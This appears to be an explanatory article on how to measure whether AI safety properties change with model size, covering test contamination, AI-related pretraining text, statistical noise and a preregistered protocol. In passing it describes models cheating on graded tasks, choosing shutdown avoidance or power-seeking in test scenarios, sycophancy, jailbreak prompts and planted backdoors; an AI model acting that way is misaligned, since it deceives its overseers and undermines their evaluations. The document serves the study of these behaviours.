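In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR doesn't regard these estimates as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

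Using the time horizon as a capability score would therefore place Sol at very different points on the axis depending on the scoring rule. A safety study should report the cheating rate, which is itself a result, beside the success rate for every model so that readers can recalculate the trend under a different rule.

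## Test questions and test-like material in the training data

A model can do well on a safety test because its training prepared it for that test. The simplest case is contamination, where the training data include test items or close copies. A developer may also train a model on the kind of task a test uses, such as multiple-choice questions, without including any of the test's items. Training text about how AI systems behave can also affect what a model does when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

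The amount of test questions, question-and-answer material and text about AI in a model's training data can vary with its release date. A test published in 2023 can't have influenced a model from 2022, but any later model may have been trained on it. Since late 2023, more developers have reported adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. The web presumably also contains much more text about AI since ChatGPT appeared.

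Contamination can also produce a trend with size when every model trains on the same text, because larger models memorise more of it, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. Suppose that 30% of a test's items leaked into the training data of two models, and that both behave safely on 70% of the items they don't remember. If the small model remembers the safe answer to 10% of the leaked items and the large one to 60%, they score

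0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 70% = 70.9% for the small model

0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 70% = 75.4% for the large model

The large model gains 4.5 points from memorization alone. Pythia's design would not prevent this. In a suite like DataDecide, where larger models train on more text, their training data is also more likely to contain the test items.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 capability tests. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and even copied a typo. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced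 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

When the researchers gave no credit for items that a model could reproduce, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This correction shows how much of a score comes from leaked items, but it doesn't estimate what the model could do without them. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100 to 3.66, but only 3.7% of the problems were left, so the model solved practically all of those. It may have trained on them too without being able to reproduce them. If larger models can reproduce more items, giving them no credit for those items could make ability appear to fall with size. Comparing the models on items that none of them can reproduce would be fairer, if enough remain.

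Contamination can also change between versions of one product. On 9 of 63 computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that were not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. All these tests measure capability, but errors in their scores will carry over into any safety study that uses the scores for its horizontal axis.

### Practice on the kind of task tested

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of practice on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU, and divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to describe training that resembled the tests. They then fitted

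accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

where *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing, *C* is training compute, and *c* marks the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. The variable *new* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. After fine-tuning, θ was close to zero and not statistically significant, and the two groups' scores followed similar trends as compute increased.

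Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the split by date can't show on its own that practice caused the gap. Two further experiments support that explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on task data and left the originals unchanged. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference.

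The other experiment used ARC, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. When the researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the text of each answer, newer models had no significant advantage. When they listed the answers with letters, as MMLU does, newer models had a large one. Because the questions were the same in both formats, the advantage probably came from newer models being better at choosing letters rather than from memorised items.

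These differences had distorted the trends with model size. Before the fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, so larger models seemed to have no advantage. Afterwards, scores in the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families all improved with compute in much the same way.

Fine-tuning also made apparent jumps in accuracy more gradual. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU accuracy began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations, the training compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the training compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The share of variation in accuracy explained by a straight line against the logarithm of compute rose from 63% to 95%. Switching from accuracy to the smoother Brier score had not removed the jump, so this jump seems to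 come more from unfamiliarity with the task than from the scoring rule.

### Does the correction suit safety tests?

The correction makes sense when fine-tuning teaches a model how to take the test without changing the trait the test measures. Fine-tuning on a refusal test would teach the very behaviour under study. If every model trained on thousands of refusals, small and large ones might all refuse 98% of harmful requests. The result would show how well models of each size learn to refuse, but not how the original models behaved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that trends among such specialised models might be preferable for safety purposes. Those trends would suit a company that plans to train a model for one job, but not a regulator asking about models already in use.

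Fine-tuning on harmless data could also affect the result, because Lu and colleagues found that training on arithmetic lowered refusal rates by different amounts in otherwise similar models.

A milder version may work for multiple-choice safety tests. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also removed the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice material only needs to share the test's format. A researcher could fine-tune models of every size on harmless questions with lettered answers, then check that refusals hadn't changed on a separate set of open-ended requests. It is easier to drop the letters and score the text of each answer, which removed the newer models' advantage on MMLU without any training.

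### Overlap between safety tests and safety training

Safety researchers often use the same public collections for both training and testing. In an audit published in July 2026, Lu and colleagues compared three refusal tests with the safety text they had used in pretraining.

| Test | Prompts also in the training source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000, including 185 exact copies | 19.6% |
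| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
| AdvBench | 2 of 520 | 0.4% |

The training source was built partly from BeaverTails, so the 19.6% does not estimate how much of that test appears in ordinary web text. The main results exclude the overlapping prompts, and the safety text still helped to preserve refusals.

WildJailbreak is also used for both testing and training. An earlier study used it to test DeepSeek's reasoning models, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training mixture for Olmo 3 that includes safety examples from it. Even if that mixture contains none of the test prompts, it still trains a model on that style of attack.

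Contamination could also make a model look less safe. The text that Lu and colleagues used includes unsafe draft answers as well as criticism of them. A model that has memorized a harmful prompt together with its unsafe answer might be more likely to comply, and a larger model might memorize more of those answers.

Many safety papers check only for exact copies of test questions. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more robust, reports that one of its comparison training sets overlaps with its attack tests in topic but not in exact prompts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination can survive the removal of exact copies, through paraphrases, online discussions, synthetic data and distilled examples. Distillation is a particular concern for studies of model size, because a small model could pick up leaked answers from a teacher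 model even if the small model's developer had filtered the data carefully.

In a rare comparison of old and new refusal prompts, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 test and ran both versions on 14 models, scoring responses from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts, and the order of the two Llama models reversed.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
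|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Difference, larger minus smaller | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

The smaller model looks safer on the old prompts and slightly less safe on the new ones. Familiarity with the old prompts could explain the reversal, but so could differences between the two sets of prompts. The new prompts sound more natural, and half of those in the test sample begin with an appeal to authority. The two Llama models also come from different releases, and the final gap of 0.03 may be due to chance.

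The wording of answers in truthfulness tests can also give away which ones are correct. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tried to identify correct answers using only six surface features, including word count. On HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, this method ranked a true answer above a false one about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TruthfulQA has the same flaw to a lesser degree, and the researchers released a cleaned subset, TruthfulQA-476. A model that learns during training what correct answers usually look like can score higher on these tests even without contamination.

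There is less evidence for sycophancy. Researchers still use questions from the 2022 Anthropic study, so later models could have been trained on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds a pattern of internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measures how strongly each training dataset activates it. This method could show that a dataset encourages sycophancy even if it shares no text with the test.

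### Training text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI changes a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

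The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents described situations like those in the "article" questions. The researchers did not use the "textbook" questions to create those documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
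| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% calls for caution because the training data had roughly 2,800 documents about each article question, nearly all ending with the safe choice. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence that the effect generalises. By the same standard, the evidence that stories of bad AI do harm is weak, since the 6-point rise didn't extend to the textbook questions. All four versions were also trained on multiple-choice questions, so familiarity with the format can't explain the differences between them.

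Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI had done worse than the ordinary-text model before this post-training, but did better after it.

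The experiment used one model size and one training run per version, so it can't show how the effect changes with scale. It does show that removing natural discussion of AI can change a score by 14 to 18 points even when model size stays the same. If a developer's larger models train on newer web text than its smaller ones, that text could account for part of a trend on questions like these.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and a second on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, without safety training.

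On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller, especially on the textbook questions. That order did not hold on other tests. In chat, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

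The weaker result doesn't show that larger models are less affected by this kind of text, because OpenAI also used fewer of the documents and a different form of post-training. But its findings suggest that multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems can exaggerate how much the documents affect behaviour elsewhere.

### Checking for contamination at each size

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
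|---|---|---|
| Searching open training data for overlap | exact copies and close matches | paraphrases, and anything in unpublished data |
| Letting a base model write past its answer | items that it can recite | items that it learned from but can't recite |
| Paraphrasing the items | reliance on exact wording | memory of the content |
| Writing new items | reliance on published items | practice on the same kind of question |
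| Comparing old and new items at each size | reliance that grows with size | differences in difficulty between the two sets |

Overlap searches usually look for a shared run of words, and OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3. Such a search can miss a rewritten question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that doesn't depend on shared wording. It gives scores near 100% for datasets a model was trained on, but related data it wasn't trained on can reach 60%, so a middling score is ambiguous.

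Writing new test questions only partly solves the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that the facts behind a new question may already be in the training data and its structure may be familiar. Models that do well on new word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

The comparison of old and new items is the most useful check for a study of size, but it needs some way to allow for difficulty. One option is to include a model that finished training before anyone published the old items. Here are some invented refusal rates:

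| Model | Old items | New items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, trained before either set | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Small | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Large | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The reference model can't have seen either set, so its 5-point drop on the new items suggests that they are harder. Subtracting 5 points from the other models' drops leaves 1 point for the small model and 7 for the large one, which may come from familiarity with the old items. The large model leads the small one by 10 points on the old items but only 4 on the new ones. The subtraction is approximate because harder items may not lower every model's score by the same amount.

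None of these checks would reveal the influence of general text about AI, which need not resemble any test item. Where the training data are open, researchers can at least report how much of this text models of each size were trained on. They can also test whether a trend on multiple-choice questions about AI appears in ordinary chat and in tasks where the model acts on its own.

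## Random variation and the small number of model sizes

Two models of different sizes will rarely get exactly the same score, even on a fair test, because chance affects both training and testing. Before calling a difference a trend, a researcher has to check that it is larger than chance would usually produce. Adding test questions reduces only some kinds of random variation.

| Source of variation | What would differ in a repeat of the study | What reduces it |
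|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | the model's reply to the same prompt | more answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Test questions | which prompts the researcher happened to use | more prompts |
| Post-training seed | the order of the examples in post-training | repeated post-training |
| Pretraining seed | the starting parameters and the order of the text | repeated pretraining |
| Departures of single sizes from the trend | depth, learning rate and other features of each size | more sizes |

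### Prompts and sampled answers

If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* independent prompts, the standard error of its failure rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. If a researcher tests two model sizes on separate sets of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.0 points. The measured rates must differ by about 1.96 × 3.0, or 6 points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.4 points, for the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

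Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance behind this error into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

Taking *K* answers to each prompt divides the within-prompt variance by *K* and leaves the between-prompt variance unchanged. Suppose a model never fails on four-fifths of prompts and fails half the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 10%. The variance is 0.04 between prompts and 0.05 within them. With 200 prompts, taking ten answers to each cuts the standard error from 2.1 points to √((0.04 + 0.005)/200), or 1.5 points, and more answers cannot bring it below 1.4. If the model instead always fails on a tenth of prompts and never on the others, repeating the prompts does not reduce the standard error.

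Real models show both kinds of variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely token, the label changed for 5–12% of prompts, partly because the grader was inconsistent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation within questions, which averaging would remove, into variation between them.

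Testing both sizes on the same prompts helps much more. Suppose a small model fails on 20 of 200 prompts and a large one fails on 10, 9 of which are among the small model's 20. An analysis that ignores this overlap gives the 5-point gap a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the small model fails on 11 prompts that the large one passes, while the large one fails on only one that the small one passes. A paired analysis takes this into account and gives a standard error of 1.7 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

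*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison between models that solve about half of them needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each typically lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also warns that the spread across repeated runs on the same questions does not include the variation between questions.

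These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, which is seldom true of jailbreak tests that put the same few requests into many templates. If each group contains *k* prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

For 20 requests in ten wordings each, with ρ = 0.5, the variance factor is 5.5, which raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 5.0. Miller found a standard error three times the simple estimate on a reading test with many questions per passage. Kaplan accounts for this problem by calculating confidence intervals from resamples of whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

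### Repeating the training

A precise comparison of two models shows only that those two models differ. A claim about the effect of size also has to account for how much the results could change if the developer trained each model again.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on harmless instructions. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that models trained with the same recipe complied with ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one run could have concluded the opposite. A study that compares two model sizes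 with one run each could also reach the wrong conclusion for this reason.

The random seed affects some measured properties more than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, while the rate of refusing harmless requests on one test differed by up to 8.0 points. Kaplan found closer agreement between two runs of his Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Their rates of aligned answers to questions about self-interest were 12.1 and 12.4 points lower than that of a model trained on correct advice.

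All of those runs started from finished models, so they leave out variation in pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) included that variation by applying the same safety post-training to 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models. Its 150 models covered 25 text collections, three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds. The text collection accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the text collection's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but chance in training clearly mattered.

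Using a single model to estimate the average for its text collection gave a standard error of 3.44 points. If models of another size vary as much, the difference between two sizes with one model each has a standard error of 4.9 points. The sizes would then need to differ by nearly 10 points for the difference to be distinguishable from random variation, no matter how many prompts the researcher used. Three pretraining runs reduce the standard error for one size to 1.99 points. Post-training one base model three times is much cheaper but, given the shares above, would reduce it only to about 3.0 points.

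*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on pretraining seeds at several sizes. It compares training runs from ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable, and the larger models kept their lead on the tasks that any of the models could do. Individual answers were less stable, with only moderate agreement between seeds.

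Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sharp jumps in prediction error during training and lower final accuracy. A study with one run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, and might then have reported that ability levels off at the largest size. Researchers can spot such runs in training logs, so they should check the error curves before interpreting a bend in the trend across model sizes.

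Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly made questions, rather than real differences in bias. They did not test this explanation. Giving every run a second set of questions would help test it, because a real difference between runs should appear on both sets. The study covered base models and included no refusal tests, so its stable accuracy scores are weak evidence that safety scores would also be stable.

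### How precisely a few sizes determine a trend

With four sizes, even a perfectly ordered trend is weak evidence. Four scores can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and if size had no effect, each would be equally likely. Two of these orders, steadily rising and steadily falling, are perfect trends, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five sizes, a perfect order gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, but a single swap between neighbouring scores raises it to 0.083.

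Fitting a line uses the distances between scores as well as their order. For *m* sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over *R* factors of ten, the 95% interval for the slope extends on each side by

t × σ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

in the form that Canale gives. Here σ is the residual standard deviation, the typical distance of a size from the line, and *t* comes from Student's t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. For five sizes over two factors of ten, *t* is 3.18 and *S* is 13.3, so the half-width is 3.18σ/3.64, or 0.87σ. That is per unit of the natural logarithm, an increase of about 2.7 times. Per tenfold increase in size, the half-width is 2.3 times as large, or 2.0σ.

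| Sizes over two factors of ten | Half-width per tenfold increase | If σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0σ | 18.0 points |
| 4 | 2.9σ | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 4.0 points |
| 7 | 1.5σ | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.1σ | 2.3 points |

Most of the gain between three and five sizes comes from *t*, because few sizes give a poor estimate of how far sizes usually fall from the line. A wider range of sizes also narrows the interval. Five sizes over a single factor of ten would give a half-width of 4.0σ, twice as large.

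Suppose that models with 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100 billion parameters fail on 10%, 13%, 11%, 16% and 15% of 1,000 prompts. The fitted line rises by 2.6 points per tenfold increase in size, with σ = 1.7, so the slope is 2.6 ± 3.5 and could be zero. A regression that treats the 5,000 replies as independent observations would give 2.6 ± 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.0001. That interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for seeds and differences in architecture, which can also move a size off the line. Adding prompts would narrow the interval further, even though there would still be only five sizes. Researchers who calculate intervals by resampling should resample the sizes as well as the prompts.

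### Related models and multiple tests

Pooled studies have more models, but many of those models share a developer or a base. For example, a study might pool 40 models from eight families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between safety scores within a family. If size varies mainly between families, the factor 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 applies again, and the 40 models provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The correlation between size and safety needed for significance then rises from 0.31 to about 0.55. Comparing sizes within each family reduces this problem because whatever the members share cancels out. Researchers usually cluster standard errors by family or resample whole families, but neither method works well with only four or five families.

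Testing many properties also creates false trends. If none of ten independent properties changes with size, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" trend at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each property would need a p-value below 0.005. For five sizes, the correction widens the interval for the slope from 2.0σ to 4.7σ. The rank test can't reach 0.005 with five sizes, but six sizes in perfect order give a p-value of 0.003.

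A less strict method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits exploratory work when the researcher plans to follow up on the results. With either method, the researcher has to count every property, prompt and scoring rule they tried, including those left out of the final paper. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can run paired, clustered and corrected comparisons, but it can't correct for tests that nobody recorded.

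### When "no significant trend" means "flat"

The slope of 2.6 ± 3.5 points per tenfold increase in model size is not significant, but this doesn't show that the trend is flat. The interval runs from −0.9 to +6.1, and at the upper end a model 100 times larger would fail about 12 points more often. Kaplan reports a similar limit for his test of 35 harmful requests, which could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no change" on it could miss a serious loss of safety.

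To claim that a trend is flat, a researcher needs an equivalence margin, the largest slope that would be too small to matter. The claim holds if the whole 90% interval for the slope lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because the researcher tests each side separately at the 5% level. Here are four invented results with a margin of ±2 points per tenfold increase:

| Slope and 90% interval | Conclusion |
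|---|---|
| 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) | flat, for practical purposes |
| 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) | a real rise, but too small to matter |
| 2.6 (0.0 to 5.2) | undetermined |
| 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) | a rise large enough to matter |

The margin should depend on the decision at hand. A developer that plans to grow its model a hundredfold and can accept 4 more failures per 100 requests can use ±2 points per tenfold increase. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any trend is "flat" by some margin. Showing that a trend is flat also requires a precise estimate of the slope. With five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, the 90% confidence interval has a half-width of 1.5σ, so even if the estimated slope were exactly zero, the interval would fit within ±2 points only if σ were below about 1.3 points.

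### Predicting beyond the largest size

Uncertainty grows outside the range of the data, even if the true trend is a straight line. For a new model at a point x₀ on the logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval extends on each side by

t × σ × √(1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

where x̄ is the average of the tested sizes on that scale. In the example with five sizes, the line predicts that a model with 1 trillion parameters will fail on 18% of prompts, and the interval runs from about 9% to 27%.

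The formula doesn't cover the risk that the line is the wrong shape. Researchers often fit a power law, a failure rate of the form aNᵇ, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. But a failure rate can combine several kinds of failure that change differently with size. Suppose that failures to understand a request fall with size while deliberate rule-breaking rises, so that the total percentage is

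8N^(−0.5) + N^(0.3)

with *N* in billions of parameters. A researcher fits a power law to the three smallest models.

| Parameters | True failure rate | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80.3% | 79.1% |
| 100 million | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 billion | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| 10 billion | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 100 billion | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The fit looks excellent up to 1 billion parameters, but at 100 billion the true rate is almost five times the prediction. The fit also misses that failures start rising again at about 25 billion. Real trends can reverse too, as they did on the Inverse Scaling tasks that became U-shaped on PaLM.

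Canale proves that when a total is the sum of several power laws with positive coefficients, a fit to small models always underestimates the total at large sizes. The proof doesn't cover failures that level off or disappear as models grow, which a fit can overestimate.

Comparing the slopes between neighbouring sizes can reveal a bend. On logarithmic axes, the example's slope changes from −0.49 between the two smallest models to −0.46 between the next two. Detecting this change would require measuring the 9% failure rate to within about 0.15 percentage points, which would take roughly 35,000 prompts even without any variation between seeds.

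A researcher can also leave out the largest model, refit the line and check whether it predicts that model's score. In the earlier example with failure rates of 10% to 16%, the line fitted to the four smaller models predicts 16.5% for the largest, close to its actual 15%. But the prediction interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so almost any plausible score would have passed this test.

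## Planning a complete study and checking someone else's

A researcher has to settle the models, training, prompts, scoring and statistics before testing anything, because each choice is harder to make fairly once the results are known. Canale's October 2026 preprint, which lists no institution for its author, is a useful study to follow from plan to conclusion. It sets out a full protocol and applies reduced versions of it twice. Canale also released the code, results and a list of departures from the plan, so outsiders can check the work.

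### The cost of reaching a safety target

Most studies of scale and safety compare how often models of different sizes misbehave. Canale asks how much corrective training each size needs before it misbehaves rarely enough. He calls this amount the alignment burden and models it as

B(N) = a × N^α

where *N* is the number of parameters, *a* is a constant and α is the exponent he wants to estimate.

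A failure can become more common as models get larger without becoming harder to correct. In Qwen2.5 base models, the share of answers that agreed with a user's stated view rose from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion. But the number of examples needed to correct this was roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and lower at 14 and 32 billion.

With an exponent of 0.48, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 3.0 times as much corrective compute (10^0.48). Whether that is good news depends on how much the developer's safety budget grows.

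| Safety budget | Growth in budget per tenfold increase in size | Change in the share that correction uses |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | none | 3.0 times as large |
| proportional to parameters | 10 times | 0.30 times as large |
| proportional to parameters squared | 100 times | 0.03 times as large |

If the budget grows as N^β, correction takes a shrinking share of it when α is below β, though the absolute amount can still rise. Canale uses β = 1, so the budget grows in proportion to the model and the threshold for α is 1. That choice suits Pythia, where pretraining compute is proportional to parameters. If developers set the safety budget as a fixed share of pretraining compute and keep tokens per parameter constant, β is 2.

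### The protocol

Canale's protocol specifies at least five model sizes covering a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Researchers start from base models so that they can apply identical safety training to each, and they leave out sizes that can't do the task.

The safety target sets a maximum for the rate of violations, the rate of refusing harmless requests, and the loss of general ability. If it covered only violations, a model could pass by refusing everything. The training must also use different kinds of attack from the test, so that a model can't pass just by learning to recognise the test's attacks.

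Every model faces a fixed attacker and one that gets stronger as the models grow. If the exponent differs between the two attackers, part of the trend comes from the attacker's strength. The researcher uses the strongest available judge, checks it against human grades, and plants known failures at every model size to measure how many the evaluators find.

Some models never reach the target. If a run ends after 4,096 examples without success, the researcher knows only that the burden is greater than 4,096. Leaving out the run would make models of that size look easier to correct than they are, and recording the burden as exactly 4,096 would understate it. The protocol uses censored regression, which can fit a line to limits such as "more than 4,096" or "between 128 and 256" as well as to exact values.

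The decision rule uses confidence intervals widened to account for testing several risks at once. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.1, an interval entirely below 0.9 means "scaling helps", and one above 1.1 means "alignment debt". An interval within 0.9 to 1.1 means that correction keeps pace with size, and any other result is undetermined. Under the full protocol, a verdict must also hold for two measures of burden and both kinds of attacker. Neither of Canale's applications met that requirement, so their verdicts rest on looser rules.

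### Registering the plan in advance

Canale preregistered both applications, meaning he deposited the plan, code and decision rule in a dated public record before examining the outcomes. As *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) explains, this guards against a researcher quietly relaxing the criterion for success after getting an inconvenient result. That study's researchers locked their prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting data.

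*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stronger version. The researchers registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released after that date, so they could not have adjusted the protocol to suit those models. Someone studying size could register a prediction for the next, larger model in a family.

A researcher can preregister a study while already knowing its likely result, and can leave things out of the plan. Howe and colleagues had already published the finding that larger Pythia models need fewer attacked examples, so the likely direction of Canale's reanalysis was public. Canale also explored jailbreaks while developing the Qwen2.5 study but dropped them before registering it.

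### Robustness in Pythia

The first application uses the adversarial training data that FAR.AI released for Pythia classifiers. Canale calculated the compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% while keeping accuracy on ordinary examples within 2 points of its starting value.

For spam detection, across eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so the compute required rose about fourfold for each tenfold increase in size. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

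The verdict uses the wider interval, 0.30 to 0.89, which gives "scaling helps". With a fixed budget, β would be 0 and the same rule would give "alignment debt", because the whole interval lies above 0.1. This is why Howe and colleagues could use the same data to describe larger models as less compute-efficient.

The training recipe also changed with size. The smallest model had up to 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest had 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' costs and lowered the exponent. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or rule this out.

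The exponent also depends on the training method. When training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model of any size reached the target against the stronger attack.

### Four corrections in Qwen2.5

For the second application, Canale trained the models himself. He used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to study three risks, and five chat models of up to 14 billion parameters to study a planted backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Like Kumar and colleagues, he trained only a small adapter for each model. The main experiment took 67 runs and 68 GPU hours.

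| Risk | Target | Exponent and interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | at most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | at most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's view | at most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | at most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | undetermined |
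| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | at most 10% | not estimable | undetermined |

These exponents measure compute. Processing one example takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so an exponent of 1 means every size needs the same number of examples. "Scaling helps" therefore means larger models need fewer examples.

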